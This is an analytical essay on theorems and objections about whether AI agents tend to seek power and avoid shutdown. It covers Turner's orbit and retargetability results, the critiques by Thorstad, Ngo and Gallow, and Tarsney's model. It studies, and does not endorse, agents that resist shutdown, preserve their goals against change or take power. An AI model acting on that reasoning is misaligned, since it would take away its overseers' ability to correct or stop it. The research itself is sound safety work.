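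This condition matters when an agent moves to a new situation, because two places can have the same layout but differ in what the agent cares about. Suppose a warehouse robot must choose between a door to one room and a door to two others, and all three rooms have the same layout. In terms of states, the second door leads to two copies of what is behind the first. But suppose the robot's goal depends only on the colour of the parcels in its room. If the single room has red parcels and the other two have blue and green ones, swapping two colours in a goal has the same effect as swapping the rooms that contain them, and the second door is best for two thirds of goals. If all three rooms have red parcels, the two doors are equally good for every goal.

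In the running fork example, a goal with one weight for being on and one for being off gives A and B the same value. This has the same effect on the ratio as merging them into a single state, lowering it from 2:1 to 1:1. With 1,000 end states behind the waypoint, goals over individual states would favour continuing by 1,000:1, but goals over the on/off feature would still split evenly.

### Which goals are plausible

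Turner's general condition applies to any set of goals, including one narrowed by features. A goal is plausible here if a designer might actually specify it. The condition requires that, for every plausible goal that favours the smaller set of options, its swapped version is also plausible. A guarantee of n to one requires all n swapped versions to be plausible.

Suppose one goal assigns 10 to shutdown, 5 to A and 0 to B. Swapping the values of shutdown and A gives a second goal, with values 5, 10 and 0. Swapping the first goal's values for shutdown and B gives a third, with values 0, 5 and 10. If these are the only plausible goals, continuing is best for two of them and shutting down for one. Without any change to the fork, ruling out the third goal makes the split even, and ruling out the second as well leaves only the first, for which shutting down is best.

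The condition applies only to goals that favour the smaller set. Adding plausible goals that favour continuing therefore never violates it, but each added goal that favours shutdown must have its own partner goals. The condition also explains the earlier result about goals over histories.

Turner applies the condition to two video games. For StarCraft II, in which players gather resources, build armies and fight, he imagines training an agent with a reward that is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end of the game. The opponent and the training method stay fixed. For Minecraft, a game of mining and building, the reward depends on how much iron ore and coal is in chests within 100 blocks of the agent's starting point after two days of game time, with a separate weight for each resource.

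| Weights | StarCraft II | Minecraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All zero | Training changes nothing, and the untrained agent soon loses | Training changes nothing, and the agent tends not to gain power |
| All negative | The agent gets rid of its resources and then doesn't mind losing | The agent keeps ore and coal out of the chests and learns little else |
| At least one positive | The agent gathers as much of that resource as it can | If training works well enough, the agent tends to stay alive |

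Rearranging the weights never moves a goal from one row to another. Turner expects no goal in the last row to produce an agent that tends to die early, so he doesn't need to check whether any partners there are plausible. But if designers would only choose negative weights, he finds no real tendency to seek power. As in the third grid, the result depends mainly on the signs of the weights, and counting goals within orbits can't measure how often designers choose each sign. Turner concedes that one could have reached these conclusions without the theory.

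A commenter objected that negative weights don't always remove the incentive. If the game began with a huge stockpile, an agent that wanted to finish with nothing might build more factories to spend it faster. Turner accepted that this could happen in other games, but in the standard version of StarCraft II the starting stock is small enough to use up on one or two units. Whether negative weights remove the incentive to build up power can therefore depend on how much the agent starts with.

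In 2023, Turner wrote that he still thought these technical claims were correct but considered them irrelevant in practice to AI alignment, because they treat the reward function as the trained agent's goal. This objection applies more to the two games than to the general condition, which we can apply to any set of goals, however an agent might come to have them.

### From counts to probabilities

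Even a complete list of plausible goals doesn't tell us how likely each one is. Turner and colleagues argue that an arbitrary reward function should be expected to favour power-seeking, but add that we have information about real reward functions, because designers usually try to specify good ones. They also suggest that it may be hard to find members of an orbit that don't encourage harmful power-seeking, though the theorems don't measure that difficulty. In the fork, a designer who only wants the agent to accept shutdown can give shutdown the highest reward. It is harder to find a goal that also makes the agent do useful work until someone wants to switch it off, and the fork doesn't model that task.

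*Natural Abstraction* adapts the theorems to study what information agents with different goals would prefer to keep. It gives a condition under which the counts put bounds on probabilities, which is that the relevant swaps leave our probability distribution over goals unchanged. For an agent that some training procedure might create, this is the distribution we assign to its possible goals given that procedure.

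The distribution needs to be symmetric only under the swaps that the argument uses. Suppose an observer of the fork thinks every goal is as likely as the same goal with shutdown and A swapped, but does not treat B this way. Shutdown is then as likely as A to be the agent's favourite, so the probability that continuing is best is at least 1/2. If the observer also assumes this symmetry between shutdown and B, the probability is at least 2/3.

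Ties weaken the conclusions we can draw about ratios. Suppose half of all goals assign equal value to the three end states, and the other half are symmetric with no ties. Continuing is then among the best moves with probability 5/6 and shutdown with probability 2/3, a ratio of only 1.25. The theorem's two-to-one ratio applies to strict preferences, where continuing is strictly better with probability 1/3 and shutdown with probability 1/6.

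Exact symmetry is not essential. Suppose each goal that favours shutdown is at most r times as likely as any of its n partners. It then follows from the pairing argument that continuing is strictly best at least n/r times as often as shutdown. If every goal that favours shutdown is exactly r times as likely as each of the others, and there are n end states behind the waypoint, continuing is best with probability n/(n + r):

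| How many times as likely each goal favouring shutdown is (r) | 2 end states behind the waypoint | 9 end states | 99 end states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The multiplier n is therefore useful even to someone who rejects equal weights, because shutdown becomes the more likely choice only when r exceeds n. If two end states lie behind the waypoint, a modest bias in the design process is enough, but if there are 99, designers would need to make each goal that favours shutdown about a hundred times as likely as each of the alternatives.

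### Whether reshuffled goals tell us about an actual agent

Thorstad objects that these reshufflings are "motivationally inert". He considers the environment from the Dreamland example before Dreamland is added, which has a shutdown state, a start state and two rooms of three states each. His agent values these eight states at (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1). It can get 3 by shutting down, at most 2 in the left room and at most 1 in the right room, so it shuts down. If the value of shutdown is swapped with that of a state in the left room, the agent goes left instead, and if it is swapped with that of a state in the right room, the agent goes right.

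For agents that maximise average reward, shutdown is strictly best for only 321 of the 1,680 reward functions in this orbit. Thorstad's agent still shuts down, because the other 1,679 ways of arranging its values don't affect its choice.

In the 2024 paper, Thorstad distinguishes two ways to interpret the count. It could describe how an agent that is uncertain about its rewards will behave, but such an agent already accounts for its uncertainty when it chooses, so further reshuffling makes no difference. Or it could measure how easily the agent might have ended up with a reshuffled goal, which would require an argument about what designers can control.

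Thorstad illustrates the problem with his own values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have ended up with those values, even if he had been born to different parents and raised differently. He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and a crime gets the highest value in 18 of them. But adding crimes to the list hardly raises the chance that he will commit one.

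In the table's notation, adding crimes in Thorstad's example increases r along with n. Suppose his upbringing gave him a 99 per cent chance of valuing help most, however many crimes were possible. With one crime on the list, the goal that favours helping is 99 times as likely as the goal that favours robbery. With three crimes, each goal that favours helping is 297 times as likely as each of the others. The ratio n/r is 1/99 in both cases, so the probability of a crime stays at 1 per cent. If r had stayed at 99, the two additional crimes would have raised that probability to about 3 per cent.

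Part of the dispute is whether an agent's probability of acquiring a good goal stays the same as the number of possible bad goals grows. That depends on the process that gives the agent its goals. Thorstad's example is persuasive for someone brought up to value helping itself, but less persuasive for an agent whose designers can only reward something that usually accompanies helping, because training may not settle which of several goals the agent acquires.

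A defender of the theorems could reply that they already allow for bias among designers. Turner and colleagues' results cover any distribution over reward functions, including one that puts all its probability on a single known goal. Suppose an observer thinks the designers of the fork's agent probably succeeded in making it accept shutdown. The observer assigns a probability of 0.4 to each of the two goals with 10 on shutdown, and 0.05 to each of the other four. There are three distinct ways to shuffle this belief:

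| End state that probably has the 10 | Probability that shutting down is best | Probability that continuing is best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Continuing is the more likely choice under two of the three beliefs, as the theorem requires, but the observer holds the belief in the top row. This majority would help the observer predict the choice only if they considered all three beliefs equally credible. The probability of continuing would then be the average of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, or 2/3, the same as with equal weights on the six original goals. The defender's reply therefore fails as a prediction, because it needs the same symmetry assumption about beliefs that it was meant to avoid making about goals.

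*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* responds to Gallow and to Thorstad's 2024 paper by stating explicitly what it assumes about agents' utilities. It assumes that every rearrangement of an agent's utilities is equally likely, and adds that any range of utility functions with nonzero volume has positive probability and that complete indifference has probability zero. The paper does not argue that the goals of real AI systems are random, and it allows that these systems may predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power.

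Even these assumptions don't always determine which option is more likely to be best. In a three-outcome version of an example from the paper, one option lets the agent rule out an outcome and get each of the other two with probability 1/2. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. The first option is better for an agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0, because its expected value is 1 rather than 0.8. The second is better for an agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, because its expected value is 0.6 rather than 0.5. To predict the choice, an observer needs to know whether the likely goals are easy or hard to satisfy, and symmetry between outcomes doesn't determine that.

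One of the paper's results avoids Thorstad's objection because it applies to each agent's actual goal. If an option expands, in every direction, the range of outcome probabilities an agent can bring about, then every expected-utility maximiser that isn't indifferent among all the outcomes will choose it.

For example, suppose a random draw sends the agent in the fork to shutdown, A or B with equal probability. The agent can take control of the draw beforehand and raise the probability of any one end state to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. An agent that values the end states at 10, 5 and 0 expects 5 if it leaves the draw alone and 6.25 if it takes control and makes its preferred end state more likely. Reshuffling the values among the end states doesn't change either number, so taking control is better under all six goals.

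In this version of the fork, the incentive to gain control is universal, but there is no general incentive to survive. An agent that values shutdown most takes control of the draw to make its shutdown more likely. The original fork doesn't meet the condition, because the agent can already shut down with certainty and continuing rules out that outcome. According to the paper, real agents will rarely, if ever, face options that meet the condition exactly, since most choices close off some possibilities.

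The result also fails if an agent can object to taking control regardless of the consequences. The paper suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent's goals, an aversion to seeking power is as likely as an attraction to it, so weaker tendencies to seek power might survive. But designers who worry about power-seeking have reason to try to produce the aversion, and this argument no longer applies once we know they have tried.

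The paper also points out that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. The observer in the last table expects the designers to have succeeded, but still assigns a probability of 0.2 to the agent continuing. Thorstad's objection removes one reason for thinking that most agents would avoid shutdown, but it doesn't show that a particular agent is unlikely to avoid it. Showing that requires evidence about how the agent acquired its goals.

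## Changing how the agent decides

Nearly every count so far relies on the assumption that the agent always picks its best available option. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli replaced this assumption with a condition on how changing the agent's goal affects its choice. Under this condition, most goals can still favour continuing even when the agent optimises badly or doesn't optimise at all.

### Retargetability

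In this framework, a decision procedure takes in a parameter, usually a utility function, and returns the probability that the agent chooses an outcome from a given set. In the fork example, the smaller set contains only shutdown, and the larger set contains A and B. The procedure is "simply retargetable" from the smaller set to the larger if a single permutation turns every parameter that makes the smaller set more likely into one that makes the larger set more likely.

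The majority result then follows from the pairing argument, but the theorem assumes the step that Turner and colleagues derived from the layout of the environment. The permutation doesn't have to be a swap, because the argument applies it only once. Multiple retargetability, which requires n permutations whose results never coincide, gives the n-to-one ratio.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the definition with several choosers. One maximises utility. Whenever it would shut down, exchanging the utilities of shutdown and A makes it continue instead, so it is retargetable. Another ignores its utility function and picks each end state with probability 1/3. It continues with probability 2/3 under every goal, so it meets the condition trivially, with no exchange needed. A "stubborn" chooser always shuts down, however its utilities are permuted, so it is not retargetable and the theorem does not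 cover it.

The condition's name can mislead, because the random chooser meets it even though nobody could redirect that chooser in the ordinary sense. The condition excludes only procedures that can keep choosing from the smaller set after the permutation. A procedure that kept choosing from the larger set would also meet it.

### Satisficers and other imperfect choosers

Turner and Tadepalli prove that the condition holds for any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of its options, as long as the larger set contains copies of the smaller one and the swaps leave the full menu unchanged. The table applies several procedures to the six goals that assign 10, 5 and 0 to the fork's end states.

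| How the agent chooses an end state | Goals that make continuing likelier | Ties | Goals that make shutdown likelier | Average probability of continuing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| At random | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Always shutdown | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

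The average is 2/3 in the first five rows because those procedures ignore the names of the end states. If such a procedure always chooses something, shuffling the utilities gives each of the three end states an average probability of 1/3. Continuing therefore averages 2/3 over the orbit, however well or badly the agent decides.

Replacing a utility maximiser with a minimiser changes the agent's choice under four of the six goals, but the majority of goals that lead it to continue stays the same size. For example, an agent that assigns utility 10 to shutdown shuts down if it maximises utility and continues if it minimises it.

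A Boltzmann chooser picks each end state with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the state's utility and the temperature T sets how noisy the choice is. At T = 1, it picks the end state with utility 10 over 99 per cent of the time. Above a temperature of about 10.4, continuing is more likely than shutting down under all six goals, including the two that value shutdown most. With enough noise, the agent therefore tends to continue under more goals, because a random choice lands on A or B more often than on shutdown.

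A satisficer accepts anything good enough. In Turner and Tadepalli's version, it chooses at random among the options worth at least some threshold. Making an agent less ambitious in this way may not stop it from favoring plans that keep it running. For example, an agent might be asked for at least a hundred paperclips instead of as many as possible. If most of the plans that produce a hundred paperclips require the agent to keep running, a randomly chosen acceptable plan probably does too.

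With a threshold of 3, the satisficer in the fork accepts the end states worth 10 and 5. If shutdown is worth 0, the agent always continues. Otherwise shutdown is one of two acceptable end states, and the agent picks it half the time. The agent therefore strictly prefers continuing under only two goals and is tied under the other four. Turner and Tadepalli report the same numbers for the satisficer, although their caption gives a strict two-thirds majority for all the procedures they tabulate. The theorem still holds, because no goal makes shutdown more likely than continuing.

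The result depends on the satisficer choosing randomly among acceptable options. If it instead considers shutdown first and takes the first acceptable option it finds, it shuts down under four of the six goals. The threshold and the fork are unchanged, but the theorem no longer applies because the procedure treats shutdown differently from the other end states.

The same thing can happen with a quantiliser, which draws at random from the best options, weighted by a base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli prove their result for a uniform base. Suppose instead that the base puts 0.8 on shutdown and 0.1 each on A and B, and the agent draws from the top half. If shutdown is worth least, A and B make up only 0.2 of the 0.5 probability in that half, so the agent still shuts down with probability 0.6. That probability rises to 0.8 if shutdown is worth 5 and to 1 if it is worth 10, so shutdown is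 more likely than not under all six goals.

So an agent can avoid the tendency if it has a built-in bias towards the smaller set, but optimising less hard is not enough. Turner has suggested imitation as a practical example. A system that copies recorded human behaviour is biased towards whatever people did, and changing a utility function it doesn't use would not redirect it.

### What the agent can be redirected between

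Turner and Tadepalli use *Montezuma's Revenge* to show that the same procedure can give opposite results depending on what its goals are about. The player starts on a platform and has five possible moves: up, down, left, right and jump. By moving down, the player descends a ladder.

If a goal assigns a reward to each first move, a maximiser moves down in only a fifth of the arrangements of five different rewards and makes one of the other moves in the rest, a ratio of four to one. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same ratio for an agent that has to learn which move is best, usually repeating the move that looks best so far but exploring another with probability ε. On each trial, this agent has at least an ε/4 chance of trying the best move. With ε = 0.2, the chance that it never does so in 100 trials is at most 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent, so it behaves almost exactly like the maximiser.

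Suppose that the player will die unless it moves down. If goals reward moves, one fifth of them still favour moving down, and the other four fifths favour a move that kills the player. If goals reward final outcomes, most of them favour moving down, because a living player can reach more outcomes. With one game-over screen and 99 other final screens, 99 goals in 100 favour moving down.

Random choosers differ in the same way. One that picks its first move at random survives with probability 1/5, while one that picks a final screen at random and then plays the moves that lead to it survives with probability 99/100. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination.

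They consider an agent less worrying if it can be redirected only between actions, but also less useful, because people usually want an agent for the results it can bring about. This is a reason to expect designers to build agents whose goals concern outcomes. That expectation does not follow from the theorem, which applies equally well to actions.

### Options the agent has not found

A reward can redirect a learning agent only towards things it discovers. Turner and Tadepalli show this by changing the learning algorithm but not the game. The reward now depends on which items the player holds at the end, with separate weights for keys, swords, torches and amulets. The first room contains a key, and the other items are beyond that room.

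DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero in published experiments on the game. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the first key, which the player needs to leave the room. It therefore never held any item, so its reward would have been zero throughout training under every choice of weights. Training would then have been identical too, so no choice of weights could have made DQN leave the room. Although its goal is adjustable in principle, DQN behaves like the stubborn chooser in this game.

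The next example is an algorithm that can also explore three rooms to the right, where it can find a sword. Suppose it stays in the first room because it gets a reward of 5 for a key and 2 for a sword. Swapping these weights makes the sword worth more, so the algorithm learns to leave and fetch it. The algorithm is therefore retargetable away from the first room.

According to Turner and Tadepalli's list of possible inventories, a player who explores these rooms can also finish with both the key and the sword. Both together are worth more than the key alone whenever the sword has a positive weight, so a fully optimising player would leave under every positive weighting. The swap is needed only if the player has to choose between the items or hasn't learned how to get both. Either way, the player stays under no more than half of the weightings.

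A reward maximiser that can reach the whole level can get the sword, torch or amulet instead of the key, so at least three times as many weightings favour leaving as favour staying. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for games with rare rewards, to be more retargetable than DQN.

This suggests that revealing options to an agent could create the tendency, and hiding them could remove it, even if the options exist all along. Suppose 99 end states lie behind the fork's waypoint and the agent chooses the best end state it knows about. If it knows only about shutdown, it shuts down whatever its goal. If it has also discovered one end state behind the waypoint, half of the possible goals favour continuing. Each further discovery raises that share, just as adding an end state to the fork did.

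Revealing new options can strengthen or weaken the incentive to keep running, depending on which options they are. Opening a locked door in a warehouse might make keeping the robot running useful for most goals, but showing an agent Thorstad's Dreamland adds options on the side of shutting down. Researchers could test this prediction by training one algorithm on a range of rewards, first with the door locked and then with it open. Turner and Tadepalli did not run such an experiment, relying instead on a map of the level and another group's published scores.

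"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" also argues that better learning algorithms will tend to be more retargetable, because people value algorithms that can learn many tasks. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for staying at the start of a game and 0 for everything else. Any reasonable algorithm learns to stay put. If the designer moves the reward to the end of the game, a weak algorithm never finds it, while a strong one learns to play through. The strong algorithm's behaviour follows the reward in both cases, which makes it more useful but also means that more rewards can produce an agent that needs to stay alive.

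In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli attributed the lack of danger at the time to the limits of existing agents, which could not learn the complex sequences of actions needed to stay active against their designers' wishes. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has since found that the length of tasks models can complete about half the time has grown rapidly. Long sequences of actions are therefore much less of an obstacle than they were. This growth does not show whether changing an agent's reward would redirect it towards outcomes that require power.

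Thorstad lists the 2022 paper among the extensions of the original theorems and expects many of his objections to carry over. One objection is that an agent may pursue some power without being willing to disempower humanity to get it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that sufficiently capable agents would take power from humanity, but this does not follow from a result that most agents would leave the first room of a game.

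### Ngo's objection and Turner's concession

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had a more basic objection to the theorems about optimal policies. He argued that in anything like the real world, the optimal policy is impossibly complex and would take infinite computing power to find. He compared an optimal table of moves to a cheat sheet, which looks like skill only in very simple cases. Ngo knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for StarCraft, but he could still make useful claims about AlphaStar, a system trained to play the game, such as that it would not take over the world.

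Turner replied that a simplified model is a sensible place to start before asking which differences from real agents matter. He could not predict how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was confident that Kasparov would not let him checkmate in two moves. Similarly, if some option is better than shutdown under most goals, a capable agent should be able to notice this even if it is far from optimal.

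The 2022 theorems address part of Ngo's objection by showing that noisy choosers, satisficers and some learning algorithms have the same tendency as maximisers. They do not address his further point that the goals an agent learns in training may be very different from the reward functions counted in the theorems. Ngo imagined, for example, that neural networks might easily learn to follow rules but rarely learn to plan. Agents could then earn high rewards of almost any kind without developing a drive towards power.

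Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that not listening to him was a serious error that greatly reduced the impact of Turner's own work. He still finds the theorems interesting under the earlier reading, as claims about utility functions inside an agent. The mathematics is the same under this reading, but designers can't directly specify the goals being counted.

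### What reward does in training

Turner's change of mind is connected to a claim about the role of reward in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent with rewards. In the policy-gradient algorithms he had in mind, the training program adjusts a network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he describes reward as roughly controlling how strongly each action in each situation changes the network. That process does not require the network to contain the goal of getting reward.

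His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out that it could press the button itself, but training has never strengthened a plan to do that. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would gradually make it care about pressing buttons instead.

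Others dispute how far this argument extends. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on a forum, cites the writer Gwern's view that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. Turner's argument was mainly about algorithms that don't plan ahead with a model of the world, and he thought that whether reward becomes the target might depend on how much an agent searches for good plans while running. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. Language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it.

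Training can remain retargetable through the reward function even if reward is never the agent's goal. The theorem can treat the whole training process as the decision procedure, which takes in a reward function and produces behaviour. The trained agent's goals don't matter, as long as every reward function that produces an agent that shuts down has a permuted version that produces one that continues. Turner and Tadepalli thought this plausible because different rewards would probably instil different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities.

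How well this works depends on what training produces when it fails to instil the intended goal. Suppose the fork's training process gives the agent a goal that matches its reward with probability s, and otherwise leaves it with a habit of shutting down. The agent always shuts down under the two reward functions with 10 on shutdown, and continues with probability s under the other four. Continuing is therefore likelier than shutdown under those four if s is above 1/2, as it was for the maximiser, but shutdown is likelier under all six if s is below 1/2.

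The count can also be a poor guide to how often agents continue. At s = 0.6, four of the six reward functions still make continuing more likely than shutdown, but the average probability of continuing across all six is only 0.4. The earlier average of 2/3 depended on a procedure that treated the end states alike, whereas this training process is biased towards shutdown. A habit of continuing would instead raise the average to 0.8 at the same value of s.

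By 2024, Turner had become much more critical of the whole project. He wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that the idea of trained agents as reward maximisers had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems, and in a footnote he called both papers "irrelevant counting arguments". The essay is mainly a criticism of the argument that training will probably produce deceptive AI systems because there are more ways to be deceptive than honest.

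It draws on a critique by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who use networks trained to add four-digit numbers as a counterexample. Almost all the functions that fit the training problems give wrong answers to most new ones, so someone counting functions would predict that the networks will fail on new problems, but they generalise.

This example is a good reason not to treat training as a random draw from all possible functions. The 2022 theorem avoids that assumption because it counts reward functions and takes the training process's response to each one as given. If the process is strongly biased towards particular behaviour, the retargetability condition can fail, as it does in the fork when s is below 1/2. The theorem gives no reason to think that a real training process meets the condition, or that its designers will choose a typical member of the orbit.

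## Changing the size and order of the choices on offer

The philosophers Gallow and Christian Tarsney have studied the incentive to seek power with ordinary decision theory, without Markov decision processes or orbits. In Gallow's model and in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, an agent has a random goal and picks the option with the highest expected value. Neither model has a discount rate, so the incentive depends on how many options the agent has, how predictable they are and which it encounters first.

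### One choice at a time

Gallow's agent assigns a value to each "world", meaning a complete way for history to go. He makes three assumptions about these values. First, before we learn anything about the agent, the value we expect it to assign is the same for every world. Second, the value it actually assigns to a world is as likely to be above this expected value by a given amount as below it by the same amount. Third, learning how much the agent values one world doesn't help us predict how much it values another.

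So in a one-off choice, the agent is as likely to prefer one option to another as the reverse, even if one is to deliver a parcel and the other is to seize the warehouse. Reflecting every value around the average turns a preference for seizing the warehouse into a preference for delivering the parcel, and the reflected values are just as likely as the originals.

With three or more options, some can still be best more often than others. Gallow shows this under the further assumption that all the values come from the same normal distribution. To measure how predictable an option is, he squares the probability of each world it might lead to, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum. The result is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for a coin toss, and it approaches 0 as the option spreads over more worlds. An unpredictable option averages over many values, so its expected value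 is seldom very high or very low. The best of several options usually has a very high expected value, so predictable options have an advantage. In Gallow's illustration, three options have chances of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being best.

This bias towards leaving less to chance never gives an option more than a 50 per cent chance of being best, because the option must beat every rival and beats each one only half the time. Gallow also proves a lower limit of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ for n options, which is 25 per cent with three options and 12.5 per cent with four. With two options, both limits are 50 per cent and the bias disappears. The lower limit applies to what he calls "grand world" decisions, where the description of an outcome includes the choice that led to it, so no two options can lead to the same outcome.

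In the fork in the running example, a waypoint that failed one time in ten broke the permutation guarantee. In a grand-world version with normally distributed values, the same failure rate lowers the probability that continuing is best only from 67 to 66 per cent. If a coin toss replaced the agent's choice at the waypoint, the probability would be 63 per cent. It can't fall below 50 per cent, however unreliable the waypoint is, because shutdown is a single option.

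That floor depends on Gallow's mirror-image assumption. With the faulty waypoint, shutting down was best for most of the goals that distributed the values 10, 9.5 and 0 among the outcomes. The assumption makes the set of values 10, 0.5 and 0 just as likely, and most goals that distribute those values favour continuing. An observer who thinks designers will make shutdown nearly as good as the best outcome has no reason to accept the assumption.

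### Choices that come later

To extend his results to sequences of choices, Gallow has to specify how an agent treats its future decisions. A "resolute" agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and takes that as given. The two make the same choices in simpler cases, but they can behave very differently if, for example, someone has rewarded the agent in advance for what its program would later do.

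In one of Gallow's examples, the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With three prizes, this is the running fork, with shutdown as the first prize. With five prizes, four of the five plans begin by waiting. If the values of the prizes are independent draws from one distribution, the agent waits on the first day with probability 4/5. If it is still playing, it waits with probability 3/4 on the second day, 2/3 on the third and 1/2 on the fourth. The bias towards having more choices is therefore largest at the start and disappears when only two prizes are left. Reordering the prizes doesn't change how often random agents end up with each one, but it changes how many times they have to wait to get it.

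An option that leads to more choices can also lower an agent's chance of surviving. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. A resolute agent with random desires is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. In a smaller version, the agent can accept one safe outcome now, or take a one-in-six risk of death and, if it survives, choose between two other safe outcomes. With normally distributed values, it takes the risk with probability 65 per cent, only slightly below the 67 per cent when the second option carries no risk. The risk of death makes so little difference because an agent with random desires is as likely to value death above the average as below it.

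Gallow separates the bias towards more choices from a bias towards survival, and Thorstad uses the distinction to question whether such agents would disempower people. Gallow also finds no general bias towards better reasoning, new technology or resources. The agent might even be biased against becoming more intelligent, because it can't predict which choices it would make afterwards.

### Whole plans and first moves

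When Gallow posted a draft of the paper under the title *Instrumental Convergence?*, a commenter objected that he had drawn too much from the even odds between any two plans. In the fork, each of the plans "shut down", "continue, then A" and "continue, then B" has an even chance of beating any other, but two of the three begin by continuing. Instrumental convergence concerns which first move the best plan is likely to contain, and even odds between pairs of plans don't determine that.

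The commenter proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers, which the agent can edit in small steps over a million turns. The agent can also use a turn to improve its technology, which makes later edits ten times as large. The commenter expected most random goals to favour improving the technology first. Gallow replied that two biases work against each other here. More plans begin with a step that opens up later choices, which favours that step, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against it. He wrote that he had "no idea which of these biases will win out".

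The commenter then removed both biases by changing the example so that every outcome was certain and the number of available actions stayed the same. Suppose the agent has two turns, and at each turn it can move a point 0.01 to the left, move it 0.01 to the right or improve its tools. There are nine possible histories, three for each first move. If the value of each history is independent of the others, as Gallow assumes, improving the tools is the best first move only a third of the time, the same as for either of the other moves.

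Other commenters objected to the independence assumption, since an agent that likes one world will probably like very similar worlds too. Relaxing the assumption changes the result completely. Whether an agent wants the point as far left or as far right as possible, it does best to improve its tools first, because it can then move the point by 0.1 instead of 0.02. Gallow's failure to find a bias towards resources and technology is therefore weak evidence about agents that want more or less of something, for which the size of an effect matters. His results apply better to goals that treat every history as a separate case.

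### Keeping one's desires

Gallow finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires, at least in simple cases. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and later choose between two prizes, a and b, or accept new desires that will make it choose a. It compares getting a with changed desires to the better of two outcomes, getting a or getting b with its present desires. Gallow concludes that the agent is more than 50 per cent likely to keep its desires. If the three values are independent draws from one distribution, the probability is 2/3, because the problem has the same structure as the fork, with accepting new desires as the direct exit and keeping the old ones as the move to the waypoint.

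Taking away the later choice removes this bias. If the agent would get prize a whether or not its desires changed, but might care about the change itself, it is equally likely to keep or change them. Offering more prizes after the change has no such effect, because the agent would choose among them using its new desires. If the agent thinks its new desires are equally likely to make it choose a or b, the probability that it keeps its old ones rises slightly, to 70 per cent with normally distributed values, because the outcome of changing is then less certain.

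*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but will lose that goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she leaves the wall unfinished on the second day, when she no longer wants it blue. On this view, she never fails to take the means to her goal while she has it.

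In a forum discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic argued that Marian makes a mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue at that moment and pressing the button is necessary to achieve that. The critic is right about agents like Gallow's, whose desires rank whole histories, including those in which they later want something else. But an agent could judge each moment by the desires it has at that moment, and Gallow's comparison doesn't apply to such an agent. Another participant pointed out that such an agent might want to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve.

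### Ranking options by power

Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes. An option gives the agent more power if the agent's later choices can then bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. Tarsney treats every rearrangement of a goal's values as equally likely but, unlike Gallow, doesn't assume that the values are independent or that mirror-image goals are equally likely.

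He distinguishes three grades of instrumental convergence. A ranking of options is weakly convergent if, in any choice between two options, a random agent is at least as likely to take the higher-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to take that option, and absolutely convergent if the agent takes it with probability 1. Each condition has to hold for every distribution of goals that fits his assumptions. He then proves results for four ways of defining a wider range:

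| What the more powerful option offers | Grade of convergence |
| --- | --- |
| Every lottery the other option offers, and more | Strict |
| Every lottery the other option offers, with room to spare in every direction | Absolute |
| A relabelled copy of the other option's lotteries, and more | Weak |
| A relabelled copy, with room to spare in every direction | Strict |

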